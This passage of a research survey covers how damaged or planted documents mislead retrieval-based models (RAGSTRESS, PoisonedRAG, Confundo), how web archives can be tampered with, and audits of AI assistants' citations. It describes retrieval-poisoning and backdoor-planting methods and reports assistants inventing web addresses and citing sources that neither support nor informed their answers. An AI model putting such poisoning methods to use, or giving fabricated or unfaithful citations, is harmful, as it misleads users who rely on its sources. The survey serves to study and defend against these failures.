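Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured how much damaged documents affect a model that reads them while answering. They started with 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. An AI model turned each into a short reference article that included the correct answer, then wrote 12 damaged versions, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

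- **Factual corruption:** the article gives a plausible wrong answer.
- **Contradiction:** the article asserts a wrong answer to create a conflict with what the model learned in training.
- **Numeric typo:** a figure is wrong, but the article still marks the correct option.
- **Relevance poisoning:** filler on the same topic replaces the useful content.

Five models answered 700 of the questions, usually with five retrieved passages provided. The table shows the percentage they got right for each kind of damage, averaged over the three severities. Guessing would give 25%.

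| Documents available | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 79 | 77 | 83 | 42 |
| Clean | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Factual corruption | 52 | 75 | 50 | 30 | 27 |
| Contradiction | 51 | 89 | 65 | 42 | 32 |
| Numeric typo | 92 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 89 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| All versions mixed | 82 | 95 | 91 | 82 | 75 |

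Every model did worse with factually corrupted documents than with no documents. Each test of one kind and severity of damage included only one version of each article, so a single false article was probably enough to mislead a model when nothing contradicted it. When both clean and damaged versions were available, about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged, but accuracy stayed between 75% and 95%. Some of the damaged passages still marked the correct answer, and clean ones could correct the others.

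The relevance poisoning results are misleading. Llama got 94% right with the filler articles and only 42% without documents, so the filler must usually still have contained the answer. The test therefore gives little idea of what happens when a page really loses its content.

Severity mattered less than the kind of damage. For factual corruption, results at the three severity levels differed by no more than about three points. For contradictions, four of the five models did worst at the middle level. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41% at that level and 56% at each of the other two. Yang and colleagues caution that the AI model that wrote the articles also set the severity levels, and no human checked them, so the pattern may partly reflect how that model wrote the articles.

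Knowing more didn't make a model harder to mislead. Qwen3-32B beat Claude Opus 4.6 by more than four points without documents, but scored 45 points lower when the documents contained factual corruption. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted false documents best, and newer models may do better. The prompt didn't tell the models to question the documents, though a commercial assistant's instructions might.

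### Outdated pages and planted ones

Yang and colleagues meant factual corruption to represent both outdated pages and data-entry mistakes. But they took their false answers from the wrong options in exam questions, not from pages that had once been right. An outdated page, such as a ferry timetable from 2019, may carry a date, and other pages may give the new times. Such clues clearly helped the larger models in Gracia's test on corrected laws.

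If an old page has no such clues, a model can't tell an outdated departure time from an invented one. The main difference is then how likely the page is to reach the model. Attackers can write text that a search system will find and a model will follow, whereas an outdated page misleads only by accident.

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. *Confundo* (2026) reports success rates of 88% on two models. It describes adding text to existing documents, which is closer to altering a page than to creating one. One passage of about 32 words was enough, and further copies helped little.

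In the same study, the retrieval system found the planted text every time when the text was tuned for retrieval. Without that tuning, it found the text only 66% of the time, and the success rates fell to 53% and 61%. Outdated pages have had no such tuning, so results for planted text probably overstate the danger from ordinary content drift. They may be a fair guide to what a new owner could do with an old page that search systems already find.

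Other documents can weaken an attack. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that, in tests with five retrieved documents, replacing some of the planted ones made the attack less effective. This fits the higher scores in the mixed condition of *RAGSTRESS*. A false claim should do less harm when it appears among several accurate pages than when it concerns an obscure subject that only one page covers. The only page about a defunct ferry company, for example, might well be on the captured domain.

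Retrieval attacks need far fewer documents than the training attacks, but they affect an answer only when the system retrieves the altered page. They also stop working once the page is removed from the search index and any stored copies are deleted, whereas a behaviour learned in training can last as long as the model is in use.

### The experiment nobody has joined up

Nobody has yet traced a real domain takeover through to a change in a production model. Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains but replaced images only in their own copy of the dataset. Graf and colleagues tested filtering and training separately, so they trained no model on the comments that had passed the filters.

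These results can't be multiplied into an overall probability because they concern different data, filters and behaviours. Missing figures include the share of pages on re-registered domains that would pass a commercial developer's filters, and the number of those pages needed to change a model trained on trillions of tokens.

A full test on live websites could put false content into other people's models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers instead add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs, at several rates, and check which ones remain at the end. This would show what survives commercial training. If a developer also published some of the documents containing these backdoors on a re-registered domain it controlled, the same run could test whether they got through the crawl and filters.

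## Tests of whether web archives show the past correctly

When a link fails or its page has changed, a web archive is often the only way to find out what used to be there. The archive reassembles the page each time someone opens it, so the result may differ from the original even though it has a date and looks complete. Researchers have tested how often the result matches a page that really existed, and they have found ways for outsiders, publishers and archive operators to change what the archive shows.

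### How an archive rebuilds a page

A web page consists of a main HTML file, which usually contains the text, and the images, style sheets and scripts that this file refers to. An archive's crawler saves the HTML file, queues the other files and fetches them when it can. Most archives store the results in WARC files, a standard format that keeps each server's response with its technical details.

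Archivists call the process of turning stored files back into a visible page "replay". Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, describe how most archives do it. For the ferry company's page, the steps would be roughly these:

1. A visitor asks for the page as it was on 12 June 2019.
2. The archive finds the copy of the HTML file closest to that date.
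3. It rewrites the links in the file, so that the browser requests the ferry photograph from the archive and not from the company's server.
4. If the archive has no copy of the photograph from that moment, it sends the closest one it has, whether older or newer.
5. The browser runs the page's scripts, which may request more files, and the archive adds a banner showing the date of the HTML file.

Suppose the crawler missed the photograph in 2019 and first saved that file in 2021, after the company had replaced the photograph with one of a white boat under the same file name. The visitor then sees the white boat above the 2019 timetable, with a banner that dates the whole page to 2019. This can happen in many places on a page, since the median desktop page needed 76 requests to load in 2022.

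### Pages that never existed

Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, describe a weather forecast page that the Wayback Machine dates to 9 December 2004. Its icons show clouds and a chance of rain, but the satellite image beside them shows clear weather. The archive saved the image nine months after the HTML, so nobody saw that combination in 2004. The page had 128 files besides the HTML, which were captured from almost two months before it to eight years after it.

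A large gap between dates can be harmless. A logo that hasn't changed in eight years is still the right logo, whenever the archive saved it. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore also look at when each file last changed, which many servers report. Applied to a ferry page saved in June 2019, their main rules work like this:

| Archive saved the photograph in | Server's date for its last change | Was this version online in June 2019? |
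|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2018 | Yes |
| 2021 | 2020 | No |
| 2021 | None given | Probably not |
| January 2019 | 2018 | Possibly |

A missing date counts against a file because it often means that the server generates the file afresh for each request.

A 2015 paper by the same researchers, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*, reports that at most 38.7% of archived pages were temporally coherent, meaning that the displayed files could be shown to have existed when the archive saved the HTML. At most 17.9% were both coherent and complete, which is the "one out of five" in the title.

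The title makes archives sound worse than they are, because a page fails the test if a single decorative image is missing or if nobody can tell when one file changed. The team's slides, *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages* (2015), describe the makeup of the average page. They cover 82,425 captures, one per month for each archived address in a sample of 4,000.

| Files on the average page | Closest capture | Capture chosen with the help of change dates |
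|---|---|---|
| Shown to belong | 41.0% | 54.7% |
| Possibly belong | 27.3% | 12.8% |
| Probably don't belong | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Shown not to belong | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| Missing | 23.9% | 23.8% |

About 5% of files were demonstrably wrong. The share of pages with at least one wrong file must be higher unless every file on the affected pages was wrong, so the slides give 5% as a minimum for pages. Ainsworth and colleagues did not check how many of these errors would mislead a reader and left that question for later work.

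The last column shows that archives could date their pages more reliably by choosing better among the copies they already have. Filling gaps from other archives made pages three to four percentage points more complete, but doubled the share of files that probably didn't belong.

Wikis can have the same fault even though they store every version of every file. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) describes how MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, displayed old versions of a page with current versions of its images. Someone comparing an old revision with a dataset should therefore trust the text more than the images.

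### Changing an old capture from outside

Wrong dates are accidents, but the gaps that cause them also give outsiders a way in. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017), in *Rewriting History*, showed that the owner of a domain could change how old pages appeared in the Wayback Machine without breaking into its servers. They describe three weaknesses:

- **Files from the live web.** Some scripts build addresses while the page is running, so the archive can't rewrite them in advance. The browser then fetches those files from the live web, where the domain may have a new owner.
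- **Files the archive never saved.** The owner of the domain can put a new file at the missing address and have the archive save it. The archive may then insert the file into the old page as the closest copy available.
- **Loss of separation between sites.** Browsers normally stop content from one website from interfering with another's. In an archive, everything comes from the archive's own domain, so this protection no longer works.

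The researchers tested an attack on a 2011 capture of the Reuters homepage. The original page had used files from another domain, which nobody owned by the time of the study. They bought that domain and used it to replace a headline and images with implausible ones, which every visitor to the capture would have seen. They then switched the attack off.

Lerner and colleagues found that a large fraction of archived pages were vulnerable to at least one attack. In most cases, only the owner of a particular domain could carry out the attack, so a stranger's opportunities depend on how many of those domains have lapsed. Along with the old site's visitors and residual trust, the buyer of a lapsed domain may get some control over how archives show other websites' old pages.

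The Internet Archive responded by telling browsers not to load files from outside the archive when they display a capture. It also added a feature that shows when it saved each part of a page. The restriction doesn't block false files saved in the archive itself, but the dates can reveal them.

### Publishers who control their own captures

In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) studied a different attacker, the page's publisher. A news site that quietly edits its articles, for example, might not want an archive to preserve the first version. They set up test sites on ten domains and asked eight archives to save at least 195 pages each. Every page had a random, unguessable address, so its first visitor had to be the archive's crawler.

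The crawlers were recognisable from their network addresses and other connection details, although archive.today's were harder to identify because it kept changing them. Publishers could therefore send an archive one page and human readers another. They could also write a page that looked normal on the live web but changed when an archive displayed it. All eight archives were open to at least one of these deceptions.

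In seven of the eight archives, including the Wayback Machine, the publisher could even change a capture after it had been saved. The exception was archive.today, which removes all scripts and keeps only the finished appearance of a page, so its captures are safer but less complete. For example, a visitor can still scroll around an online map archived in the Wayback Machine, but not in archive.today's copy.

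Kirchner and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the archives in April 2025, and seven replied. Perma.cc, an archive run by a Harvard library group, released several fixes, and the Internet Archive and archive.today discussed possible defences with the researchers. The researchers tested only their own pages, so the study does not show how often real publishers exploit these weaknesses.

Someone who has just bought a lapsed domain mostly can't use these attacks to rewrite its past, because the publisher has to prepare the page before the archive saves it. But the buyer can use them on pages archived after the purchase. The new owner of the ferry domain could send archive crawlers a harmless page about boats while showing readers the form that takes card payments. An investigator who later searched an archive for evidence of the fraud would find only the harmless page.

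### Why the fingerprint of a page keeps changing

One possible way to detect tampering is to compare cryptographic hashes of an archived page taken at different times. Aturban and colleagues tested this on 16,627 captures from 17 public archives. They replayed each capture 39 times between November 2017 and January 2019, each time combining the hashes of all the page's files into a single value. They left out the archives' banners and used unmodified files where an archive provided them.

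Only 11.55% of the captures gave the same hash in all 39 downloads, while 16% gave a different hash each time. About 40% had already changed by the second download, within two days of the start.

The causes they describe were mostly innocent:

- A page from the US Fish and Wildlife Service contained a script that chose one of three pictures at random.
- Perma.cc's security provider disguised email addresses differently on each visit.
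- Archive.today referred to itself under several domain names.
- Temporary errors left images missing or incomplete.

The hash also covered technical details, so it could change even when the page looked the same. The 88% is therefore not an estimate of how many captures had visibly changed or how many someone had tampered with.

Some changes did affect the content. In November 2017 the researchers requested a church's website as it was in August 2008, and the Wayback Machine returned that copy. Six weeks later, the same address led to a 2009 copy with different content. In another case, a page from 2014 lacked a picture. Requesting the picture made the Wayback Machine fetch it from the live web, and by the next day the 2014 page included a picture saved in 2017. It may well have been the right picture, but if its domain had changed hands in the meantime, the new owner could have chosen what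 appeared there.

A hash check that flags seven in eight archived pages is no use for finding the rare one that somebody has altered. Aturban and colleagues conclude that at large scale, it can be impossible to tell ordinary changes from malicious ones. Removing scripts would make pages more stable. WebCitation, which saved few scripts, had the highest share of captures with a constant hash, at 37%, but it also displayed many pages badly.

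### Archive files that reveal tampering

Hashes work much better on stored files than on replayed pages. A WARC file doesn't change between downloads, and neither does a file in the newer WACZ format, which packs the same content with an index. Anyone with the file and a trustworthy record of its earlier hash can check whether it has changed.

The hash also needs a reliable date. Aturban and colleagues describe OriginStamp, a service that combines all the hashes it receives in a day and records the result in the Bitcoin blockchain, much as Gracia did with research plans. If someone later changed a file, its hash would no longer match the record. The record can't show that the original file was genuine, since someone could invent a page and timestamp it immediately.

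The main obstacle to checking large public archives is access. The Internet Archive doesn't let the public download the WARC files behind its general collection, and Aturban and colleagues think it probably never will. It does publish hashes of individual captures. But anyone able to alter a capture might also be able to alter the archive's list of hashes, so an independent check requires a copy of the list stored somewhere else.

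Several research projects have recorded hashes of documents so that later changes can be detected. ARCHANGEL and WARChain stored the hashes in blockchains, and an earlier project by Aturban's group deposited lists of hashes in several web archives at once. None had come into wide use by 2023, and none could confirm that a particular combination of files had ever appeared together on one page. Nelson (2018) rejected blockchains as a solution in *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages*. A blockchain can protect a recorded hash, but that doesn't help if the archived page produces a different hash on the next visit.

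### The archive.today dispute

These checks matter most when the archive's operator can't be trusted. *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) illustrates this with a private archive called "Michael's Evil Wayback", which saved a NASA page on carbon dioxide levels in July 2017. By October, the same capture showed altered content.

In 2026 Wikipedia's editors found evidence that Archive.today, a free service with an anonymous operator, had altered captures too. It has no connection to the Internet Archive. English Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to it. *Wikipedia Deprecates Archive.today After Its Owner Seemingly Launched a Targeted DDoS Campaign* quotes the blogger Jani Patokallio, who says that around 11 January the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood Patokallio's blog with requests.

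Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February, as Mitchsavl (2026) recounts in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*. Many hesitated to drop archive.today because it had the only surviving copy of some sources. On 18 February, evidence emerged that the archive's operator had changed some captures, replacing one of the operator's aliases with Patokallio's name. *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDoS attack* reports that this made it look as if Patokallio had written comments on someone else's blog, and that the archive later reversed the changes.

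English Wikipedia's discussion closed on 20 February with a decision to stop using the archive, remove existing links to it and eventually block new ones. French Wikipedia also blocked it. An administrator declined a request to block it on all Wikimedia projects, because too many of them used it and English Wikipedia's decision wasn't enough to settle it for the rest.

Some editors thought this went too far. One objected that the discussion had closed too soon after the evidence appeared, and that a single unusual case didn't prove a general willingness to falsify captures. The known changes seem to have been few, and all the reported ones concerned one feud, but a reader can't tell which of an archive's other captures are unaltered. Editors could point to evidence of the changes because one had posted links to archived copies of the altered pages.

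Archive.today was also the only archive where Kirchner and colleagues couldn't alter a capture from outside. Removing scripts protects captures from publishers and the owners of old domains, but not from the archive's operator.

### Publishers that block the Internet Archive

An archive can only help if it has a copy of the page, and many news sites now try to prevent copying. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that publishers including The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. started blocking the Internet Archive because they feared AI companies would use its collection as training data. By June, Techdirt put the number of local outlets doing the same at 340. Sandlin (2026), in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, cites a separate Forbes count of 23 major news sites blocking the archive.

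These are counts of websites, so they don't show how many articles will go unsaved. The blocks may also fail to prevent some saves. Many sites list their crawling rules in a robots.txt file, and Kirchner and colleagues found that when a user asked to save a page, the archives they tested either didn't request the file or ignored it. A server that refuses the crawler's requests is harder to get around.

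Coverage of older pages is a poor guide to what will survive from now on. The Internet Archive found copies of about 72% of the addresses in Pew's sample, but those pages date from before the recent blocks. It also relied on status codes without checking the pages' contents, so some of the copies may be little more than error messages.

The gaps are likely to be largest in recent news, where an assistant's answer may depend on an article only a few days old. If the publisher later deletes or rewrites the article, nobody can check what the assistant read. Readers could also mistake an address without an archived copy for one that a model made up.

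### What a capture date proves

Suppose a developer has a capture of the ferry page dated 12 June 2019. How much the date proves depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the capture date can show |
|---|---|
| The site sent the archive a timetable with an 18:40 departure that day | Good evidence, if 18:40 is in the HTML file and nobody has altered the capture |
| The photograph above the timetable was online that day | Little, without the photograph's own dates |
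| Other visitors saw the same page | Likely, but a server can treat crawlers differently |
| The company published the timetable that day | Only that it was online by then |
| The last boat really left at 18:40 | Nothing beyond what the site stated |
| The ferry company still owned the domain | Nothing, without the registration history |

Training on archived text avoids some of these problems. Most of a page's text is usually in its HTML file, which Common Crawl saves without running scripts, so pictures from other years can't affect it. But text that the site showed only to crawlers still gets into the training data.

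Pairs of images and captions are more exposed to mismatches. A developer who repairs an old URL list by taking the closest archived copy of each missing image could pair the caption "red ferry at the quay" with a 2021 image of a white boat. Unless the list's compiler published hashes of the original images, the best clue to a mismatch is the image's capture date, since the date of the page it came from can be misleading.

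An assistant that looks up archived pages has to check when each page was captured. If it requests the ferry page as of December 2024 and the closest capture is from 2025, the archive may return the new owner's gambling site. An assistant that went by the requested date would then mistake the gambling site for the ferry company's last page.

If the assistant opens the capture in a browser, scripts may change the text or load files from other dates. Many archives provide the original HTML without rewritten links, which is better evidence of the wording. However, Aturban and colleagues found that some archives alter even these "raw" copies. A matching capture in a second, independent archive makes tampering by one operator much less likely. It is weaker evidence against a dishonest publisher, who can send the same false page to both.

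## Audits of the citations that AI assistants give

A citation from an AI assistant can have a working link and still be wrong. The page may not support the claim, or the model may have generated the answer from its training and attached the page afterwards. Auditors therefore ask four questions about a citation, and time affects the answer to each differently.

| Question | How to check | What time can do |
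|---|---|---|
| Does the address work? | Request the page | A good link can die after the answer |
| Did it ever exist? | Look for an archived copy, or a record that a search tool returned the address | A page can vanish before any archive saves it, and then look invented |
| Does the page support the claim? | Compare the two | An edit can remove the support |
| Did the answer come from that page? | Change what the model reads and see whether the answer changes | The fact stays the same, but the test needs the page as the system read it |

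AI assistants can also cite links that are already dead. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a 15-day experiment in which researchers published pages, tracked how AI search platforms cited them, and deleted the pages after day 11. Citations fell, but Doubao, a Chinese assistant, still cited deleted pages on days 12 to 15, and several other platforms did so at a low level. These platforms had probably kept stored copies or not yet refreshed their indexes.

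### How many addresses fail

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested whether cited addresses worked and, if not, whether they had ever existed. They report totals of 53,090 addresses from ten systems and 168,021 from three more. Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not resolve, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated.

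They sorted the addresses in three steps:

1. Request the address with a program that identifies itself as an ordinary browser.
2. Count the address as non-resolving if the server returns an error code in the 400s or 500s, or doesn't respond. A 403, the usual sign of a blocked robot, is the exception.
3. Look up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, and count it as stale if the archive has a copy from any date and as hallucinated if not.

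The ten systems, all from 2025 or earlier, had answered the 100 research questions in DRBench, a test in Chinese and English. Two are deep-research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report. The other eight answer using a search tool.

| System | Addresses | Did not resolve | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
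| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |

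The addresses in the table add up to only 23,269. The figure of 53,090 probably includes addresses from other DRBench systems that Rao and colleagues left out of the comparison. They excluded 13 systems, three of them because every address was classified as hallucinated, which made them doubt that those systems had searched the web. The upper limit of 13% depends on these exclusions.

About 65% of the failed addresses from OpenAI's deep-research agent were stale, apparently because the agent had found real pages that were already gone from the web or disappeared before the check. OpenAI's four search models had about 109 failed addresses between them, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results, but the researchers could not see the search process to confirm this.

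Chance is unlikely to explain that zero. If only a tenth of the failures had been stale, the odds of finding none among 109 would be about 1 in 100,000. A shared technical fault is more plausible. For example, if the products added tracking text to every address, the archive might have failed to match those addresses to pages it held.

Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep-research agents hallucinate addresses at a higher rate than search models, 10.7% against 4.8%. But nearly three quarters of the deep-research sample came from Gemini's agent, which gave 113 addresses per question, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search models' average. The difference therefore reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general.

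### Differences between fields

The other 168,021 addresses came from answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to questions that experts in 32 fields had written for ExpertQA. Overall, 8.2% did not resolve. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude. Rao and colleagues don't divide these failures into stale and hallucinated addresses. The table shows some of the fields with the highest and lowest rates.

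| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 10.2% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 7.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 5.3% | 7.1% | 17.4% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 4.6% | 8.6% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| Economics | 3.9% | 7.4% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Business | 3.0% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages often fail because health organisations keep revising their guidance and reorganising their sites. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude's failure rate in medicine was more than three times Gemini's on the same questions. The search index behind each product must also matter. Rates varied by 17 percentage points between medical specialities, so a field's average is a rough guide at best.

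Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the lists of sources that each product's search tool returned, so these figures don't quite measure citations. GPT-5.1's lists averaged 46 addresses per question, but the model gave only 11 per question when it later checked its own links with urlhealth, a tool the researchers built. The differences between fields may therefore reflect how many dead pages remain in search indexes more than what readers find in answers.

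### Can an archive tell a dead page from an invented one?

Gaps in the archive make real pages that have disappeared look invented, which raises the measured hallucination rate. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but still call their rates lower bounds, on the mistaken grounds that gaps can make hallucinated addresses look stale.

A later audit, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of the size of the error. It drew on 171,264 conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated. The researchers used a similar rule, but looked up an address in the Wayback Machine only after a 404 or 410 error, which both mean the page is missing. The donated records also listed search results, so the researchers could tell whether a cited address had come from the product's own search.

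| ChatGPT's citations | Returned by its search | Not returned by its search |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 159,580 | 8,930 |
| Worked | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| Unclear (blocked, timed out and so on) | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| Stale | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Labelled hallucinated | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A model can't have invented an address that its search tool gave it, yet the rule labelled 3,190 of those addresses (2.0%) as hallucinated, twice the share among addresses that had not come from the search. Unless the search tool itself returned faulty addresses, most of the 3,190 must have been real pages that disappeared without leaving a copy. Another 2,566 missing pages from the search results did have a copy, so the rule mislabelled about 55% of all the missing pages from search results.

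That error rate casts doubt on some of the earlier results. The archive had no copy of 35% to 38% of the failed addresses from OpenAI's deep-research agent and the two Claude models. Gaps in the archive alone might produce a higher share than that, so those three systems may have invented hardly any addresses. Gaps are a weaker explanation for the 72% from Gemini's deep-research agent and the 100% from the four OpenAI search models. The comparison is rough because the two audits cover different questions and probably different kinds of page.

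Temporary failures can inflate the count too. Rao and colleagues used a full browser to reopen 600 addresses that had given unclear responses. About half of those that had failed to connect turned out not to be dead, as did 99% of those that had returned a 429 code (too many requests). Their main audit counted both kinds of response as failures, except on Reddit. The rule would therefore label a live page as hallucinated if the archive had no copy of it.

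Other errors make the rates too low. Between 7% and 17% of the ExpertQA addresses, depending on the model, returned a 403, and Rao and colleagues did not count these as failures. Many were on academic publishers' sites. In the browser check, only 0.3% of such addresses seemed dead, but 84% showed only a paywall or a block page. A block page shows that the publisher's site is running, but not that the article exists. If a model made up a plausible address on a journal's website, the auditors would probably get the same page and not count the address as a failure.

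An audit that checks only for a success code can count an invented address as working. About one in eight of the sites that Zhang tested returned one for random addresses. The audit would also count a link to a ferry timetable as working if the domain had been re-registered and the link now loaded a gambling site.

In October 2026, Zhang requested the addresses cited in ExpertQA's original answers, which AI systems had produced in 2023. Judged by status code alone, 11.8% were dead. The share rose to 16.0% when Zhang also counted pages that loaded but contained an error message, substitute content or a parking notice.

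The hallucination rates are therefore estimates with errors in both directions, and neither upper nor lower bounds.

### Newer models mostly cite what they find

Amani and colleagues also gave 1,000 prompts from real conversations to models released between February and May 2026. The rule labelled 1 of GPT-5.3's 534 cited addresses as hallucinated, 6 of Grok-4.3's 4,406 and 121 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 6,790. All of Claude's citations came from its search results, so those 121 were more likely real addresses missing from the archive than invented ones.

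By spring 2026, invented addresses seem to have become rare in ordinary answers with web search. The test doesn't show how often they occur in long research reports, where Gemini's older agent did worst. None of these audits of commercial assistants covers a model released after May 2026, so the rates for systems in use at the end of 2026 are unknown.

An audit describes a short period, even if the model doesn't change. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracks which pages of a website ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited most often over 90 days. Within two weeks, about two thirds of the variation in citations between pages was repeatable. Ten weeks later, 14% of the variation was still shared for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity. An auditor who repeated the same questions after a few months would probably check a rather different set of pages.

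### Whether the page supports the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For every citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the text. An AI model judged topic and support. These are some of the results, published in May 2026:

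| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only clicks the links would get a far too favourable impression of these reports. But the last column is probably too harsh, because Onweller and colleagues assume that a citation covers all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If a model writes five sentences and cites one page at the end, the judge tests all five against that page, including any that are background or the model's own conclusion. The judge also fails any sentence it is uncertain about.

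The researchers say their sample had 130 questions, but every model's success rate at producing a cited report is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

When the models searched more, the cited pages supported a smaller share of their statements. The share for GPT-5.4 was 79% when it could make only two tool calls (searches and similar actions) and 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, since the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Their rule for assigning sentences to citations could account for part of the decline, if longer research led to longer passages between citations.

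Amani and colleagues' results suggest that some of the missing support is elsewhere in the same answer. They split answers into single claims and compared each claim with the pages the system had retrieved. For 30% to 46% of claims, the citation directly after the claim supported it. Other claims had support from a page cited elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only from a search result that the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of the retrieved pages.

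A misplaced citation is a smaller fault than a false claim, but it makes later checks much harder. If the cited page goes offline, an auditor may look for an archived copy of the wrong document. The reader may never have heard of the page that supplied the fact.

In specialised fields, too, AI assistants often cite real sources that don't support the text. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, introduced SourceCheckup, an automated test of medical answers. GPT-4 with web search invented no web addresses in that test, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that the sources didn't support.

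*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a June 2026 audit of biomedical research agents, which cited papers and clinical trials by identifier instead of web address. Only about 0.7% of 4,863 identifiers were invented. GLM-5.1 was the exception, at about 15%, mostly because it recalled clinical trial numbers from memory. Of the citations that existed, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim. The questions and scoring differed from those in Onweller and colleagues' test, so the lower figure doesn't show that these agents cite better than the models tested there.

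Most unsupported citations were probably unsupported from the start, with content drift explaining only a small part of these failures. Of the citations from 2023 that Zhang could still check, only 5.8% no longer supported their claims three years later. Onweller and colleagues found that 23% to 61% of statements from the main commercial models were unsupported, and they presumably checked them soon after the models wrote them.

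However, Zhang could read a usable page for only about 40% of the claim-source pairs. Refused requests, errors and dead pages made up most of the rest, and nobody knows how many of the blocked pages had changed. Unreadable pages also distort comparisons between AI systems. ExpertQA's original answers drew on either Google's results or a stored collection of web pages called Sphere. A program could read 45% to 47% of the sources from Google but only 33% of those from Sphere. An auditor who counted unreadable pages as failures would mark down the Sphere answers partly because their sources were harder to open.

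### Correct citations that played no part in the answer

If an assistant answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that supports this, the citation is correct. It is faithful only if the page affected the answer, and almost any model would have given the same answer without it. Wallat and colleagues point out that the text is the same whether or not the page affected the answer, so comparing the answer with the page can't show whether the citation is faithful.

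They therefore designed an experiment, which they ran in 2024 on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of another passage without any explanation.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage among its sources.

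If the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase, it has probably matched words instead of relying on what the passage explains. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had added the phrase to a random document, 57% when they had added it to a passage that the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% when they had added it to a passage that the model had cited for something else.

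Wallat and colleagues summarise their result as "up to 57%" of citations being unfaithful, but that figure comes from one test condition, in which they had planted the tempting phrase, and is not the rate for ordinary citations. The test also leaves the cause uncertain, because a passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" might influence the model's answer even if it is poor evidence.

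Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with a control that the original lacked. On questions about Wikipedia articles, they found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. Two gave unfaithful citations about as often as the model they had started from, and the third did so slightly more often. This would be expected if the training rewarded only the answer, since a model gets the same reward whether it reads the answer in a source or recalls it from memory.

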